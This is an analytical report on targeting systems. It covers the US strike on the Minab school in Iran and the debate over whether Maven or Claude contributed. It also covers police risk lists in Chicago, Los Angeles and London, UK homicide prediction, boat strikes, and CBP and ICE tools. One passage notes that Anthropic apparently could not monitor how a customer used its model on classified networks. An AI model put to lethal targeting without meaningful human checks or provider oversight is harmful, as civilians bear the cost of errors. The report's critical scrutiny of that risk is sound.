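The mission then went beyond negligence and found that American forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Under the law of war, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so the term can apply even though the missile was precise and hit the building it was aimed at.

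"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission said it reached its finding without any American reply to its questions or full disclosure of the Pentagon's investigation. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the war-crime finding, though its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict.

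Recklessness is the hardest part of the finding to establish from outside. The missiles' accuracy shows that someone meant to hit the building, but not what that person believed it was. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. On that view, much depends on what the officers knew about how old their information was. An officer who approved the strike knowing that nobody had looked at the site for years took a conscious risk, while one who saw an entry marked as current may only have been careless.

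### Different accounts of the intelligence

According to Reuters, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not sufficiently verified it. Leaks from the Pentagon's review instead describe a building that American records still classified as part of a naval base. The two accounts concern different kinds of information, a person's location on a particular morning and a building's use over several years.

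Both accounts could be true. A report about a commander might explain why the military attacked the base that morning, and the old classification might explain why the school was among the points it hit. The mission also criticised the failure to update targeting intelligence, so its account overlaps with the leaks. But the mission had no access to American records, and the Pentagon has not said whether a commander was the reason for the strike.

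Whether the target came from a fresh report or an old list affects both the legal case and the argument about AI. If a fresh report about a commander led to the strike, someone probably had to consider the building that day, and failing to look at a recent image of it would be harder to excuse. If the target came from an old list, it is possible that nobody in the final stages thought about the building. The 2019 note does not establish recklessness, because the people who approved the attack may not have known what an analyst had recorded in a separate system.

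In their coverage of the UN report, Reuters, the Associated Press and Axios describe no finding about AI. The evidence that Maven was involved in the error therefore comes from the American side.

### Whether AI caused the error

Early suspicion fell on Anthropic's model Claude, partly because the strike came days after a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with Katrina Manson's account that computer vision, not the language model, finds the targets. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school as a target.

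No published evidence shows that AI caused the error directly by picking out the building as a military target, and the leaked findings suggest that it did not. American records classified the building as a naval facility before the analyst's note of 2019, and the Army only began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. The classification had once been correct, but nobody changed it when it became outdated.

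There is better evidence for overreliance on Maven. A platform that combines many sources on one screen can lead users to believe it contains everything the military knows, which gives them less reason to request a manual check. Semafor's sources describe such a check, in which specialists closely compare satellite images to find changes, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. If staff skipped this check because they trusted Maven, the software contributed to the deaths without making an error.

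This would differ from the usual examples of automation bias, such as one that law professor Rebecca Crootof describes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). In 1988, a combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, despite data that contradicted the icon. In Minab, the people who approved the strike apparently did not have the contradicting evidence in front of them. Telling them to be more sceptical of the screen would have helped only if they had also looked for newer information.

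Speed is another possible link. If comparing old and new images took two hours per site, checking the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would take 2,000 hours, or a full working week for 50 analysts. Maven may have let the military prepare strikes faster than it could check them. But the school was a fixed site that could have been checked before the war, and more than six years passed between the analyst's note and the attack. Lack of time on the first day of the war cannot explain why nobody corrected the record in 2020 or 2023.

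Crootof argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not whether the military used AI. She points to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan in which people read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other was the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce such harm and later eliminated the positions. Michigan Public (2026) puts the cut at 90% and reports that these staff helped confirm that targets were military and compile no-strike lists that included schools. Another analysis in Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether their removal had helped enable the attack.

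Without Maven, the old classification would still have been in place and the analyst's note would still have gone unread, which supports Crootof's argument. A competent check of a recent satellite image would probably have saved the school with or without Maven. But AI could still have mattered, and Crootof doesn't claim otherwise. She expects it to spread the effects of bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale". Deciding to let software replace hours of analysts' work is also a decision about the process, so the leaked findings are criticisms of both the process and the use of AI. Without Maven, the military might have attacked fewer sites on the first day, and the school might not have been one of them.

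Palantir could reply that the military is responsible for the data it enters. That would be a fair answer to the charge that Maven invented the target, but a less convincing one to the charge that targeting software should warn users when an entry rests on old images. Crootof notes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so the company might pay little in court even if a design fault were proven. Its reputation could still suffer, and in November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company was putting new emphasis on protecting civilians.

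Maven's records could resolve much of this dispute. If they are as complete as its defenders say, the Pentagon should be able to establish when the school was added to the target list, how old the image was, whether the screen showed the image's date, and who approved the entry.

### Publication, punishment and compensation

President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran for the strike. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike, which does not amount to accepting responsibility. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

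An independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). When the UN mission reported on 17 September, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the results (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The mission had asked for information and a meeting with American officials but received no answer.

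Efforts to make officials answer for the strike have therefore depended mostly on leaks. Cooper faced questions in Congress, but Congress had no published report to check his answers against. Nobody is known to have faced questions there over the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Nobody is known to have been disciplined or prosecuted for the Minab strike.

The families are not known to have received any compensation from the United States. Human Rights Watch argues that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation. Neither can force the United States to pay. Crootof finds that neither American nor international law provides a remedy for civilians whom an army harms by accident, so the families' position is even weaker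 if Washington maintains that the strike was an accident.

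## Evaluations and audits of police lists of suspected gang members

Police use lists that rank people by suspected gang membership or likely involvement in violence to decide whom to visit, watch or warn. The Pentagon has not released its findings on how it chose the Minab school as a target, but these police lists have had far more outside scrutiny. Inspectors in Chicago and Los Angeles and the data regulator in Britain have examined such lists from the inside, and researchers in Chicago compared people on one list with similar people who were not on it.

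### How Chicago scored people

The Chicago Police Department used six versions of a statistical model between 2012 and 2019, and the first five produced its Strategic Subject List. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model and calculated its scores.

The first version estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim, using only two inputs, both based on joint arrests. A man had a first-degree link to a homicide victim if police had arrested him together with Ben, who was later killed. He had a second-degree link if police had arrested him with Carl, and Carl with Ben. The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. The researchers fitted a curve to the data, in which the estimated risk rose more steeply with each additional link. Some people with many links appeared thousands of times more likely to be killed than the general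 public. Estimates this high were partly an artefact of the curve, so the researchers capped the score at "500+". The model was very simple, but its weights came from data rather than an official's judgement.

Later versions of the Chicago Police Department's risk model estimated whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used a person's age at their latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the recent trend in their involvement in crime, and any gang affiliation. The sixth version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

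Headquarters staff used the first scores and their own intelligence to draw up a list of 426 people, which they sent to the 22 district commanders in March 2013. Commanders received almost no instructions. Most districts only told officers to contact the people on the list, either by visiting their homes or by approaching them when they saw them. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that researchers observed at the department's management meetings never mentioned the list.

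### What RAND's comparison found

Headquarters had left some people with high scores off the list, so researchers from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, could look for a comparison group. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave the most weight to those most similar to the listed people in age, arrest record, previous police contact and risk score. The weighted group provided about as much statistical information as 273 people. The researchers then compared both groups' outcomes over one year.

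The table gives RAND's estimates of how being on the list changed the odds of four outcomes. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Odds ratio, listed against comparison | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
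| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |

RAND found no sign that the list protected anyone, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall or rise in the risk of becoming a victim. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared. But when the researchers repeated the test with false starting dates up to six months earlier, they found similar or larger drops, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

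The finding that listed people were more likely to be arrested is based on very few cases. Police arrested nine listed people for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. The ratio of 2.88 differs from nine divided by five because it comes from a model that also adjusts for differences that remained after matching. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

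If the effect is real, the two main explanations are that being on the list led people to commit more shootings, or that it made police more likely to arrest them for shootings. Saunders and colleagues favour the second. The department told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. This may have helped police solve shootings, but the model was designed to predict victims, so people it had identified as likely victims came under suspicion.

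The list was also a poor predictor of who would be killed. Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on it, or 0.7%. Those three were also 0.7% of the 426 people on the list. That death rate was about twice the rate among other people with links to a homicide victim, and more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure covers a longer period and many more kinds of involvement, so it does not show how much the model had improved.

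### The inspector general's findings

Chicago was already using the fifth version by the time RAND published its evaluation of the first. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. The inspector general's review of the last two versions therefore dealt mainly with data quality and how officers used the scores, and could not establish whether the newer models reduced violence.

The programme had grown to score everyone whom police had arrested at least once in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. It could score a driver arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim who had never been arrested, because the department had no identification number for such victims.

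The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything people did, or stopped doing, in that period. Some records included crimes dated after the supposed offender's death. Others listed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. In the department's own data, 16% were confirmed gang members. All officers could look up the scores, and some arrest reports included them. The department also shared scores with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors, although its senior technical staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

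The scores helped the department choose people for visits in which officers offered social services, but anyone who received such a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The models counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a person could face this risk partly because of an offence they were never convicted of. Commanders could also use a score as one of ten criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

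The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal funding ran out. It had told the inspectors of its plans in August, before they published their report, so the audit may have contributed to the decision but did not force it. The department had never obtained a copy of the model from the institute, so it could not have run the model itself.

### Points lists in Los Angeles and London

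Police in Los Angeles and London ranked people using points that officials set by hand. Neither system used machine learning, although Los Angeles analysts looked up people's records on a Palantir platform.

The Los Angeles list was part of Operation LASER, a programme that started in 2011. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any previous arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. From 2017, analysts gave five points for every violent arrest and every gun incident in the past two years. Each police area was supposed to list at least the 12 people with the most points.

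In practice, many areas did not follow the formula. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas for its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) and found that five accepted informal suggestions from officers and two didn't use points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among the 255 people with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. The fixed minimum of 12 names probably made this worse, because areas with too few real targets still had to fill their lists.

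Being on the list often had little visible effect. The database contained no updates for almost 30% of the people in it, and when officers tried to contact someone or carry out a probation check, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. For about half of the recorded actions, including most arrests and stops, the inspectors couldn't tell whether the programme had prompted them. The police suspended the list in August 2018, during the review.

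London's Gangs Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police developed after the 2011 riots, worked in a similar way but on a larger scale. Officers in each borough used police intelligence and evidence of violence and weapons offences to score people they believed to be gang members, and graded them red, amber or green. The Matrix also scored people as possible victims.

In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, found that the Metropolitan Police were using their Gangs Matrix unlawfully. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the database had a valid purpose but did not properly distinguish victims from offenders, and the police shared it too widely. The ICO also found that for several years nobody had effectively overseen or audited the data centrally, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with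 gangs matrix enforcement notice*. The ICO issued an enforcement notice requiring changes, and the police later removed 374 people from the database.

Many of the people on the Matrix posed little known risk. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reported that 38% had a harm score of zero at any given time, and that people stayed on the list for more than two years on average. According to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by MOPAC, the mayor's office that oversees the police, the police had cut the list to 1,933 people by December 2021, about half its peak size, but 65% still had a green grade and 80% were black.

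These inquiries gave the public more accountability than any of the military cases. Inspectors with access to the records could trace how officers had built the lists, although in Los Angeles they often couldn't connect a list entry to a later stop or arrest. Police leaders also had to answer to outside bodies. The people listed gained much less. Only four of the eight Los Angeles areas that inspectors visited sent letters telling people they were on the list, and the police proposed an appeal process only when they were redesigning the programme. None of the three inquiries reported that an officer had been disciplined for wrongly listing someone or that anyone had received compensation. A wrong label can also affect a person's dealings with other agencies, as when immigration authorities use alleged gang membership in a deportation case.

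### How police attention feeds back into the scores

Putting people on a list can produce evidence that seems to justify listing them. Officers pay more attention to people on the list, so they record more of what those people do. If these records count towards the next score, listed people stay near the top even when they behave no differently from anyone else.

Suppose two men each do ten things a year that an officer who saw them would record, such as meeting a known gang member. Officers record 10% of these events for someone who isn't on the list and 30% for someone who is. Each record adds one point. The first man starts with six points and the second with five, and the list has only one place.

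| | Listed man | Unlisted man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| After one year | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| After two years | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| After three years | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The gap grows by two points a year, which is the ten events multiplied by the difference between the two recording rates. After three years the first man has almost twice as many points, although both men have behaved identically. If the department checked its list by comparing new records, it would find that the first man had three times as many as the second and conclude that it had chosen well.

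Deleting old points limits the effect but does not end it. If points expired after two years, the first man would eventually level off at six points and the second at two. The first man would stay on the list indefinitely, and no one could tell from the records that a one-point difference had put him there.

Parts of this feedback loop existed in real programmes. In Chicago, listed people had about 50% higher odds than the comparison group of having at least one new contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter. Saunders and colleagues suggest this may be partly because officers filled in more cards for listed people, rather than because they met them more often. This makes little difference to the loop, because scores depend on what officers record. In Los Angeles, some recorded contacts added points directly to a person's score, though police staff said that only contacts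 related to an incident with a gun should count.

The evidence for a complete loop is weaker. RAND found no significant increase in listed people's overall chance of arrest, and the first Chicago model didn't use contact cards. In Los Angeles, officers did so little about many listed people that police activity can't have added many points to those people's scores. No audit followed the same people through several rounds of scoring to measure how much being on one list raised their next score.

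RAND's results suggest that comparing arrests with victimisation could help detect such an effect. Arrests depend heavily on whom police suspect, while becoming a shooting victim depends little on where police are looking. The list was associated with more arrests for shootings but with no clear change in victimisation. An evaluation that counted only arrests might have concluded that the list was very good at identifying dangerous people.

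Assessments of racial bias in these lists also rely on police records. The Los Angeles inspectors found that the ethnic make-up of the active list was close to that of people arrested for violent crimes. In London, MOPAC found that offending history was the strongest predictor of being on the Matrix, and that ethnicity was a weaker but still significant predictor. If officers watch black neighbourhoods more closely, they will record more offences there, and a list that matches arrest figures will look fairer than it is. Homicide figures are less affected by this problem, and young black men in London do suffer disproportionately from gang violence, so biased recording is unlikely to explain the whole racial disparity.

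### The case for the lists

Police have a good reason to concentrate on a few people. Of the London shootings in 2021 in which someone was hit, police linked 81% to gangs. An officer who has time to visit ten people should choose those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. Without a list, the officer has to choose from memory and personal impressions.

The Metropolitan Police said that its use of the Matrix "saved lives" (BBC News, *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*). The mayor's *Gangs Matrix Review* (MOPAC, 2018) partly supports this. It found that people offended less and became victims less often after they were added to the Matrix, and that the improvement lasted after they were removed. But it acknowledges that the data were too limited to identify the reasons. Police tend to add people after a violent period, and many such periods end without any intervention. Young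 men also commit fewer crimes as they get older.

In Los Angeles, the LASER programme's research partner, which had also helped to design it, reported that homicides in Newton, the first area to use LASER, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. It also reported that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other areas. LASER also sent extra patrols to places with many gun crimes, so these figures don't show what the list of people contributed. The inspectors later found that violent crime in those patrol zones across the city fell by 5% between 2017 and 2018, compared with 4% outside them.

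The evidence is better for focused intervention without an algorithm. In focused deterrence, police and community workers meet members of violent groups, warn them about the consequences of further shootings and offer help. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2012 review of many such programmes, which found promising reductions in crime. But the people who ran those programmes selected the participants by hand, and nearly all the studies measured crime in the whole community rather than what happened to the participants.

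Forecasts of where crime will occur have also produced some positive results. In a field trial, Mohler (2015) found that patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on analysts' predictions had no significant effect. Developers of the software co-wrote that study. In another trial, police used predictions to choose blocks for extra attention, and the study found no reduction in property crime.

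Chicago therefore tested a prediction with hardly any intervention, so its failure doesn't prove that a list combined with a serious programme of support would fail too. The harm from a wrong entry also depends on what police do next. An unnecessary search or a harsher charge can damage someone's life, whereas an unnecessary offer of job training wastes some money.

### Current lists and research on predicting homicide

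London's Metropolitan Police abolished the Gangs Matrix on 13 February 2024. Jacques (2024), in *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*, reports that the police replaced it with another scoring system, the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the harm of the violence they are involved in, whether or not they belong to a gang. This removes the need to decide who is a gang member, one of the most disputed steps in the old system. The police described the scoring methods as academically tested, but their announcement gave no figures on how well the scores predict violence.

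The British government has also studied whether it can predict who will kill. Documents obtained by a campaign group and published in Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describe a Homicide Prediction Project that began in January 2023. Greater Manchester Police supplied data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims and witnesses. The Ministry of Justice expected information about mental health, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power". It told Statewatch that the project was a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", according to Desmarais (2025). The documents also mention "future operationalisation", so officials had at least considered using the results, but the documents don't show that a score has affected a decision about anyone.

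The ministry has published a study that may have come from this work, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. The prime minister had asked in 2021 whether better data sharing between police and probation staff would improve risk assessments, and the study responds to that request. The researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. Like the NSA's test with seven couriers, this measures how well a model predicts known past cases, but it can't show whether acting on the predictions would prevent a killing.

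Killers are so rare that most of the people a homicide prediction tool flags would probably never kill anyone. The NSA's search for couriers has the same problem. Scoring only people on probation should help, because a larger share of them commit serious violence. Accuracy may also differ between ethnic groups. Statewatch cites the ministry's own research, which found that an older tool for predicting reoffending worked less well for black offenders than for white ones.

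The ministry is now considering similar methods for children. In August 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative analytics for youth justice* described the first meeting of an advisory panel, where one member recommended working through practical examples, perhaps developed with the communities affected. Research had already begun. The EU, by contrast, prohibits some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime that are based solely on profiling.

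### Why the findings may not carry over to military systems

Police lists are easier to evaluate than military ones because most of the people on them remain alive and in the same city as people who are not listed. Researchers can follow them for a year, compare them with similar people and count shootings, which police usually learn about whether or not the people involved are listed. After an air strike, nobody can observe what the person killed would have done, and the army may have only its own files to show whether they were a militant.

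The interventions also differ too much for the results to transfer directly. RAND found that a list which mostly led to extra police contact did not measurably reduce shootings, but this is not evidence about whether killing the people on a military list weakens an armed group. The accuracy of a two-input model from 2013 also cannot be used to estimate the accuracy of a system that combines intercepted calls, drone video and satellite images.

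The organisational failures are more likely to recur, because they had little to do with how sophisticated the software was. Chicago kept using old scores, just as the American military kept an old classification of the Minab school. Los Angeles required a minimum number of names, and Israeli officers described pressure to find more targets. Armies may avoid some of these mistakes, since their targeting boards check names more formally than a Los Angeles police area did. But the police departments' problems became public because inspectors could open the databases, interview staff and publish what they found. A secret military list could have the same faults for years without anyone outside the organisation knowing.

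## Disclosures and court cases on cartels, borders and immigration

The US government has revealed much more about how it selects people for immigration arrests than about how it selects suspected drug boats to sink. Immigration agencies publish privacy assessments and a yearly inventory of their AI systems, and their officers may have to testify when someone they arrested sues. The military says little about its campaign against alleged smugglers at sea, and most of the people it targets are killed, so they cannot sue.

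### Boat strikes and Maven

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom President Trump called members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Similar strikes have continued there and in the eastern Pacific. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that 81 vessels had been destroyed by 1 December 2026. The Associated Press gives a slightly lower death toll of at least 246, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

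US Southern Command, which runs the strikes, has had Maven for years. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, by the newsletter writer theiceman, gives the fullest account of the connection. A Palantir product sheet lists the command as a user and describes a feature that searches hundreds of kilometres of imagery for objects. Cameron Stanley, formerly the command's science adviser, told Katrina Manson that the command had used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded. An unnamed official told her that Maven had helped to detect, classify and intercept more than three dozen suspicious vessels.

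None of this shows that Maven found any of the boats the military has sunk. When asked, the command refused to answer, citing operational security. A source told theiceman that Special Operations Command insisted it had not used Maven in the strikes. In March 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, to promise not to use AI in decisions to use lethal force. Donovan instead described the previous night's targeting: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His answer rules out a machine giving the order, but software could still have picked out the boat.

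Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, believes that the campaign's speed and its small, fast targets suggest that Maven was used. The speed is the weaker reason, because analysts could manage the campaign's pace without AI. Eighty-one vessels in 15 months is about one every five or six days, compared with about 340 targets a day in Iran. The Coast Guard had also been finding and boarding smugglers' boats for years before the strikes began.

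Detecting a fast boat doesn't establish who is on board or why. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) points out that almost every strike killed one to four people, whereas the first killed 11. Eleven is a strange number for a drug run, and a senior Pentagon official has admitted that victims of human trafficking may have been among them. WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, says some of the campaign's victims had no part in the drug trade and many others were poor men who crewed boats for modest pay.

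The Coast Guard still seizes boats in the eastern Pacific without killing their crews. A boarding party soon learns whether the intelligence was right, so boarding records could show how often it is wrong. A missile destroys most of that evidence, and U.S. Southern Command's public statements don't replace it. Its *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026) justifies that strike by saying the boat was "operating along established narco-trafficking routes", a phrase the command repeated on 30 November, when it killed six more people. The command added that "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat's involvement, but did not identify the dead or say what drugs they were carrying.

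### What a terrorist designation changes

In February 2025 the State Department added Tren de Aragua and several Mexican cartels to its list of foreign terrorist organisations. Knowingly giving a listed group material support is a crime, banks must freeze the group's money, and the government can bar or deport its foreign members. Prosecutors still have to prove a suspect's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the listing does not authorise killing members.

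For that, the administration relies on a separate claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with what it calls "Designated Terrorist Organizations". The Justice Department has classified the legal opinion behind this claim, and the full list of the organisations is also secret. According to theiceman, Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that designation lets it target a group's "members, affiliates, and vessels" in international waters.

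The word "affiliates" could cover a deckhand whom a smuggler hired for one trip. Even in a real armed conflict, he would normally count as a civilian, because carrying cocaine is not taking part in the fighting. The administration's position therefore replaces the rules for arresting criminals with the rules for killing enemies, and also defines the enemy very loosely.

| Government action | What officials must establish | Who decides |
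|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Usually a jury |
| Deporting someone whom officials lawfully admitted | A legal ground for removal, by clear and convincing evidence | Usually an immigration judge |
| Immigration arrest without a warrant | Reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and likely to escape before a warrant arrives | The officer, subject to later review in court |
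| Boat strike | Affiliation with a designated group, to an undisclosed standard | A military commander |

The standard in the last row is secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether a software match, an informant's tip or a boat's route would meet it.

### Claude and the raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and took them to the United States to face drug charges. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Two sources told Axios that the military had used the model during the operation itself. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment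 on any specific operation.

Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* notes that it remains unclear what Claude did. Claude is unlikely to have chosen the target, since US prosecutors had charged Maduro in 2020. It could have summarised reports or translated messages about his movements, but that is a guess.

Scientific American reports that, after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that the company might disapprove, which Anthropic disputes. The question worsened a quarrel over the company's contract terms. If Anthropic had to ask, it probably couldn't determine from its own monitoring how a customer was using its model on a classified network.

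| Activity | Confirmed by officials | Reported or inferred | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat strikes | Southern Command has access to Maven | Maven probably helped to find boats, in one lawyer's view | Software picked out a boat that the military then struck |
| Intelligence on smugglers | Maven identified a vessel that a crew later boarded | Maven helped to intercept more than three dozen vessels | AI ranked suspected cartel members for attack |
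| Venezuela raid | Nothing | The military used Claude during the raid | Claude helped to choose or locate Maduro |

### How the Automated Targeting System screens cargo and travellers

There are far more public documents about the Automated Targeting System used by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) explains that the system handles cargo and people differently. It scores every shipment by applying weighted rules to shipping records, and in some places it automatically holds shipments that score above a threshold.

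The system compares travellers with watch lists, warrants and rules that describe suspicious patterns. These patterns come from officers' experience, past cases and intelligence reports. A traveller either matches a rule or doesn't, and an officer reviews each match. The assessment states that travellers "are not assigned scores". But *Automated Targeting System*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, describes the Transportation Security Administration, another DHS agency, as scoring air passengers, so the statement may not cover the whole department.

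The Brennan Center gives an example of how a rule might work. If intelligence suggests that people who have spent time in a certain region are more likely to commit terrorism, CBP could flag everyone whose tickets or visa forms show a trip there. Analysts would look up further records, and officers might question these travellers or search their phones. The system would produce a match instead of a number, but this makes little difference to the travellers being questioned.

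The role of machine learning in the system is less certain. The Brennan Center says CBP also models threats from historical data, and Just Security found that the department's reports reveal almost nothing about how this works. The Intercept (2018) described a DHS contract with the company DataRobot for models that would identify high-risk passengers in less than a second. Under the contract, the software was expected to flag some people wrongly and required to become more accurate when it encountered those mistakes. This is difficult because a search can show that a traveller wasn't carrying drugs, but not that he wasn't planning an attack, and nobody searches the people the model misses.

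DHS has never published a proper evaluation of the system. The Brennan Center read all 14 of the department's published data-mining reports and found 29 cases in which the system had helped officers identify someone they then arrested or turned away. Only nine began with the system's own assessment of risk, and none illustrated its predictive models. DHS hand-picked these examples, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but it would have had good reason to include a predictive success if it had one it could publish. A former DHS official said that the passenger rules outperform random inspection, "but not always by much".

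The system also ranks people who may have overstayed their visas and passes the list to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses it to open cases.

### Drivers with suspicious routes

Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe how the Border Patrol, another part of CBP, monitors American roads. A network of cameras reads number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on where they started, where they went and which route they took. Agents pass some of these tips to local police, who find a traffic offence to justify stopping the car. The reporters couldn't find out how the algorithm decides which routes are suspicious, so it may follow hand-written rules.

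In 2022 Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to a town near the border, stayed the night and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," one deputy said after the search. Schott sued, and his lawyers recovered messages that the deputy had deleted from a WhatsApp group. The messages showed local police and federal agents swapping tips about drivers.

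Taken literally, the deputy's remark would mean a precision of 10%. A former Border Patrol agent in California claimed he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successful case that relied on plate patterns alone. The three men were probably describing different things. The deputy's remark may cover searches that had nothing to do with the algorithm, and the agent was choosing which of its alerts to act on. Without a log of every alert and every search, it is impossible to tell from these statements how accurate the program is.

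### How ELITE leads officers to a neighbourhood

ICE's best-documented targeting tool is Palantir's ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* contains a reconstruction of a leaked manual. The tool places possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their address, using data from the health department and other agencies. According to Fortune (2026), the data include information from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Palantir also has a $30 million contract to build a broader platform, ImmigrationOS.

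The confidence score estimates how likely somebody is to live at an address. It does not assess risk or whether the law allows ICE to deport them. The score affects where officers choose to go. In testimony quoted in 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, an officer said that a team would skip a house with one pin and a 10% chance of finding the person, and go where the population was denser.

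Suppose a house has one pin with a score of 90%, and an apartment complex has 30 pins with scores of 40%. If the scores are accurate, officers can expect to find 0.9 targets at the house and 12 at the complex. A team that needs several arrests will choose the complex, even though about 18 of its 30 addresses would probably be wrong and many neighbours have no connection to any target. Ranking by density can therefore favour places where the information about each person is poor.

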